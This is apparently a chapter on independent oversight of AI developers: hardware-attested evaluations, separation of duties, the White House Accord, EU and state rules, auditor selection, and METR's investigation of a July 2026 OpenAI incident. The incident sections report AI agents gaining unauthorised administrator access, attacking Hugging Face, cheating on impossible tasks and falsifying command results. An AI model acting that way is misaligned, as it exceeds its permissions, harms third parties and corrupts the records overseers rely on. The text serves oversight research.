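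People outside the company also need evidence that the model it releases is the one it tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the evaluation in a protected part of a computer, where memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the evaluator loads encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the data to the result. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash.

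The researchers built a prototype for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Protected testing cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for ordinary testing on a graphics chip. Testing on the same kind of processor without protection cost $2.61, and the paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares this with the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version answered 51% of questions correctly on a standard test, compared with 59% for the full version.

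If the hardware maker is trustworthy, a signed statement proves which tests the company ran on which model, but the evaluation team still has to judge whether the tests were any good. NIST asks for assessors who do not assess their own work. It allows them to come from inside the organisation, so a separate team can qualify.

### What separation costs

Separation slows down debugging, and engineers will object to it for that reason. During a four-hour review, the run gets through more than 8,000 episodes. The company can reduce the delay by giving the training team a copy of the grader with sample tests, which engineers can change freely. Any engineer can also remove a faulty task from the live run without approval. Removing a task cannot create a false pass, but a team could remove tasks to hide failures, so the log has to record each removal.

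Separate containers and hashed logs cost little compared with training a model, and the daily rechecks rescore only 0.6% of episodes. Building a second pipeline and employing five evaluators cost much more. Protected hardware is the hardest item to justify at current prices, but the company needs it only for the final tests.

A start-up with four engineers cannot have two teams. For small organisations, NIST accepts assessments by people who work on the system if independent experts then review the results carefully. The start-up could pay an outside expert to recheck 300 episodes and keep its logs in write-once storage at a cloud provider. It could also require two engineers to approve each change to the grader. These substitutes are weaker than separate teams because a founder who controls every account and salary can override all of them except the outside expert's copy of the hashes.

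Emergencies need faster access than two approvals allow. NIST recommends two approvals for moving or deleting audit records, but drops the requirement when an immediate response is needed for public safety. In the imagined company, one person can stop the run at any time, but restarting it requires two people. This rule is an inference from OpenAI's experience in June 2026, when a test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Engineers also have an emergency account that works for an hour, alerts the evaluation team and logs every action. The account cannot delete log entries, since an emergency almost never requires destroying evidence. If engineers use the account every week, it has become a routine way to override the controls, and the evaluation team should find out why they use it so often.

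The strongest objection is that AI now writes much of the infrastructure, and two people cannot carefully read thousands of lines of new code a day. The company can require human approval only for the main grader, the program that writes the log, and the lists of permissions, and can avoid changing that code during a run. But each of the 10,000 tasks has its own tests, most of them written by a model, and people will never read more than a fraction of them. To check these tests, the company depends mainly on the random rechecks, which are useful only if the second pipeline's tests do not come from the same model.

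## Outside auditors and rules for AI developers

The company imagined in the last section divides a training run's duties among its own teams, but it still keeps the records that outsiders use to judge it. Customers and investors compare AI developers by benchmark scores, while governments and researchers read system cards and incident reports. A developer's own employees produce all of these, and a bad result can delay a release or lower the value of their shares. Recent rules require developers to publish more of these records, but most let the developer decide who checks them.

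### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each test whether those controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

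The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws. A June executive order, also voluntary, lets companies show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot block a launch. A company that ignored the Accord would risk embarrassment. If it falsely told investors it had complied, they might be able to sue over that statement, but not over the missing audit.

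On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The commitments include no date for the auditors to finish their work.

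Each company will therefore hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards to be audited against, and those standards will be its own. If a company's standard requires only that a monitor read some of its agents' transcripts, a company whose monitor reads 1% of them would pass an honest audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair. American accounting firms largely policed one another until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the job to an outside board.

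### Three lines inside the company

The Accord's layers resemble the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes for companies of every kind. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its everyday risks. The second is specialists, such as security and compliance staff, who set rules and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

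Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In the ExploitGym tests of July 2026, the researchers running the agents would have been the first line, and the security staff who received the alerts the second. An internal auditor, the third line, would have checked beforehand whether anyone had the authority to stop a test, and told the board if nobody did.

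In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that an internal audit team could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Directors usually learn about risks from the executives they are supposed to supervise, so a separate source of information matters. Schuett also warned that internal audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practices. WorldCom's internal audit was vulnerable to capture because its head reported mainly to the chief financial officer.

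The December commitments are less clear than the model about who does what. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the internal team and the outside auditor will both "monitor model safety". Under the September text, both instead test whether the company's monitoring works. An auditor who also runs the monitoring would be checking their own work. This may be loose wording in a press statement, but each company will have to choose a meaning when it writes its auditor's contract.

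### Who chooses, pays and gives access

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the Accord by obliging developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. It also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

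Under the code, qualified independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. The developer chooses them, and can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The second exception could apply often. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the developers, reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments and that evaluators lack common technical standards.

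The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. A developer is legally required to grant this access, whereas admitting evaluators under the Accord is only a promise. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

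California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require any to. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

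New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Neither law requires an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

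| | Outside check required? | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who gives access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promised, but not by law | Company | Company | Company |
| EU code and AI Act | Under the code, with exceptions | Company, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Company, for evaluators it appoints | Company, but the Commission can demand it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Company, if it wants one | Company, if the checker takes a fee | Company |

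Letting a company choose its auditor can weaken the audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company has a weakness that any one audit firm would notice 80% of the time. If the company must accept the first firm it is assigned, the weakness goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If it can instead ask four firms for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one misses the weakness is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, assuming the firms' mistakes are independent. Gujarat prevented this by assigning auditors at random.

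Under Sarbanes-Oxley, independent directors hire and pay the auditor. This is a weaker remedy, but AI developers could adopt it without a new law. The Accord already calls for a committee that could do this. If the chief executive hires the auditor instead, the committee will receive reports from someone who depends on the person they are reporting on.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company can see how it produces its records as well as the records themselves.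 But they could also come to depend on the staff around them, so such a law would need to specify who appoints them, who pays them and who can remove them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain. An established company might welcome costly audits because smaller rivals cannot afford them. A $5 million audit costs 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 5% for one that takes in $100 million.

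The danger is real, and the small companies that had to comply early with section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley did lose market value. Lawmakers can reduce it by exempting smaller companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Amodei's proposed wait would also slow the leading companies first, which counts against the idea that it would protect them. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a government power to block training, because large companies have more lawyers and lobbyists to help them win approval.

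Sacks welcomed the Accord, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But the Accord gives them more control over their own supervision than Amodei's plan would. They write the internal standards, hire the auditors and have agreed to meet regularly to set best practices. If capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, the charge fits the Accord better than Amodei's plan.

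Evaluators that are independent of the companies also face criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about dangerous AI. An evaluator with strong views about AI risk may look harder for problems or exaggerate them. Using several evaluators with different backers would help, but there are few to choose from.

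### An investigation on the company's terms

The investigation of OpenAI's July incident shows what outside investigators can achieve when the company controls their access. On 29 July 2026, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate only seven questions about a period OpenAI had chosen. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators concluded that the test's impossible tasks had contributed. This finding is useful, but it also places part of the blame on a benchmark that other people had designed.

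The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done anything worse. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI's dates ran from the agents' first administrator access to Artifactory to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a reason for these dates, but they excluded the days when agents got furthest into its own systems.

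OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators' private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They kept one safeguard, a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, apart from the cases they noted.

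METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. This seems to threaten METR's independence less than an equal fee would, because the investigators used it for the investigation. METR depends more on future access, which OpenAI can refuse, than on this free use.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and let them use its models at ten times the original rate. If they had published after the first visit, their report would have left out the falsified command results, and neither they nor their readers would have known that anything was missing.

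Critics argue that this investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, limited the questions and could remove text, and it can decline to invite the same people next time. Some critics want investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

The investigators concede that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked.

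The outside auditors' published findings suggest that OpenAI did not control their answers. They contradicted the company on the motive for the attack and reported the falsified results, which a company trying to control the findings would hardly have allowed. But the critics are right that OpenAI limited the questions. Nobody outside the company was allowed to examine how its training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI did not need to change any finding about it.

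METR had worked under similar rules for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. A company could still weaken a conclusion by withholding the evidence for it, because readers might then take the conclusion for a guess.

### What a full inquiry would need

The day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR described the access that a thorough investigation of such an incident requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which can be compared with what Wijk and colleagues received:

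| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps and almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
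| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the agreement |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

Running the research model would have let the investigators change one condition at a time, for example by giving it only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated. But OpenAI had blocked access to the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it also removed the best way to find out why the break-in happened. METR would go further and retrain models without parts of their training data to see which parts had caused the misconduct.

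METR accepts that narrower inquiries can give the public basic facts sooner, as the one at OpenAI did within about six weeks of the attack. A longer inquiry could have followed. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and a clean report at the lower level is much weaker evidence. For *limited assurance*, they mainly ask questions and compare figures, then report that they noticed nothing wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, they test the records and controls themselves and give a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly stated.

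Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, they get more access to confidential information and staff, and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, they would check continuously, using methods that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top levels depend on technical methods that nobody has yet fully developed.

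The scale would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough one. On this scale, the OpenAI investigation had some features of a higher level, such as confidential transcripts and conversations with staff. But the investigators could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had to accept the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted.

An AI company's records can also be false when the company is honest. OpenAI could have handed over every transcript in good faith, and some would still have contained results that its agents had invented. To rule this out, an auditor has to examine how the company's systems record what a model does and run tests on those systems. None of the commitments for 31 December guarantees auditors that access, so it will depend on each company's contract.
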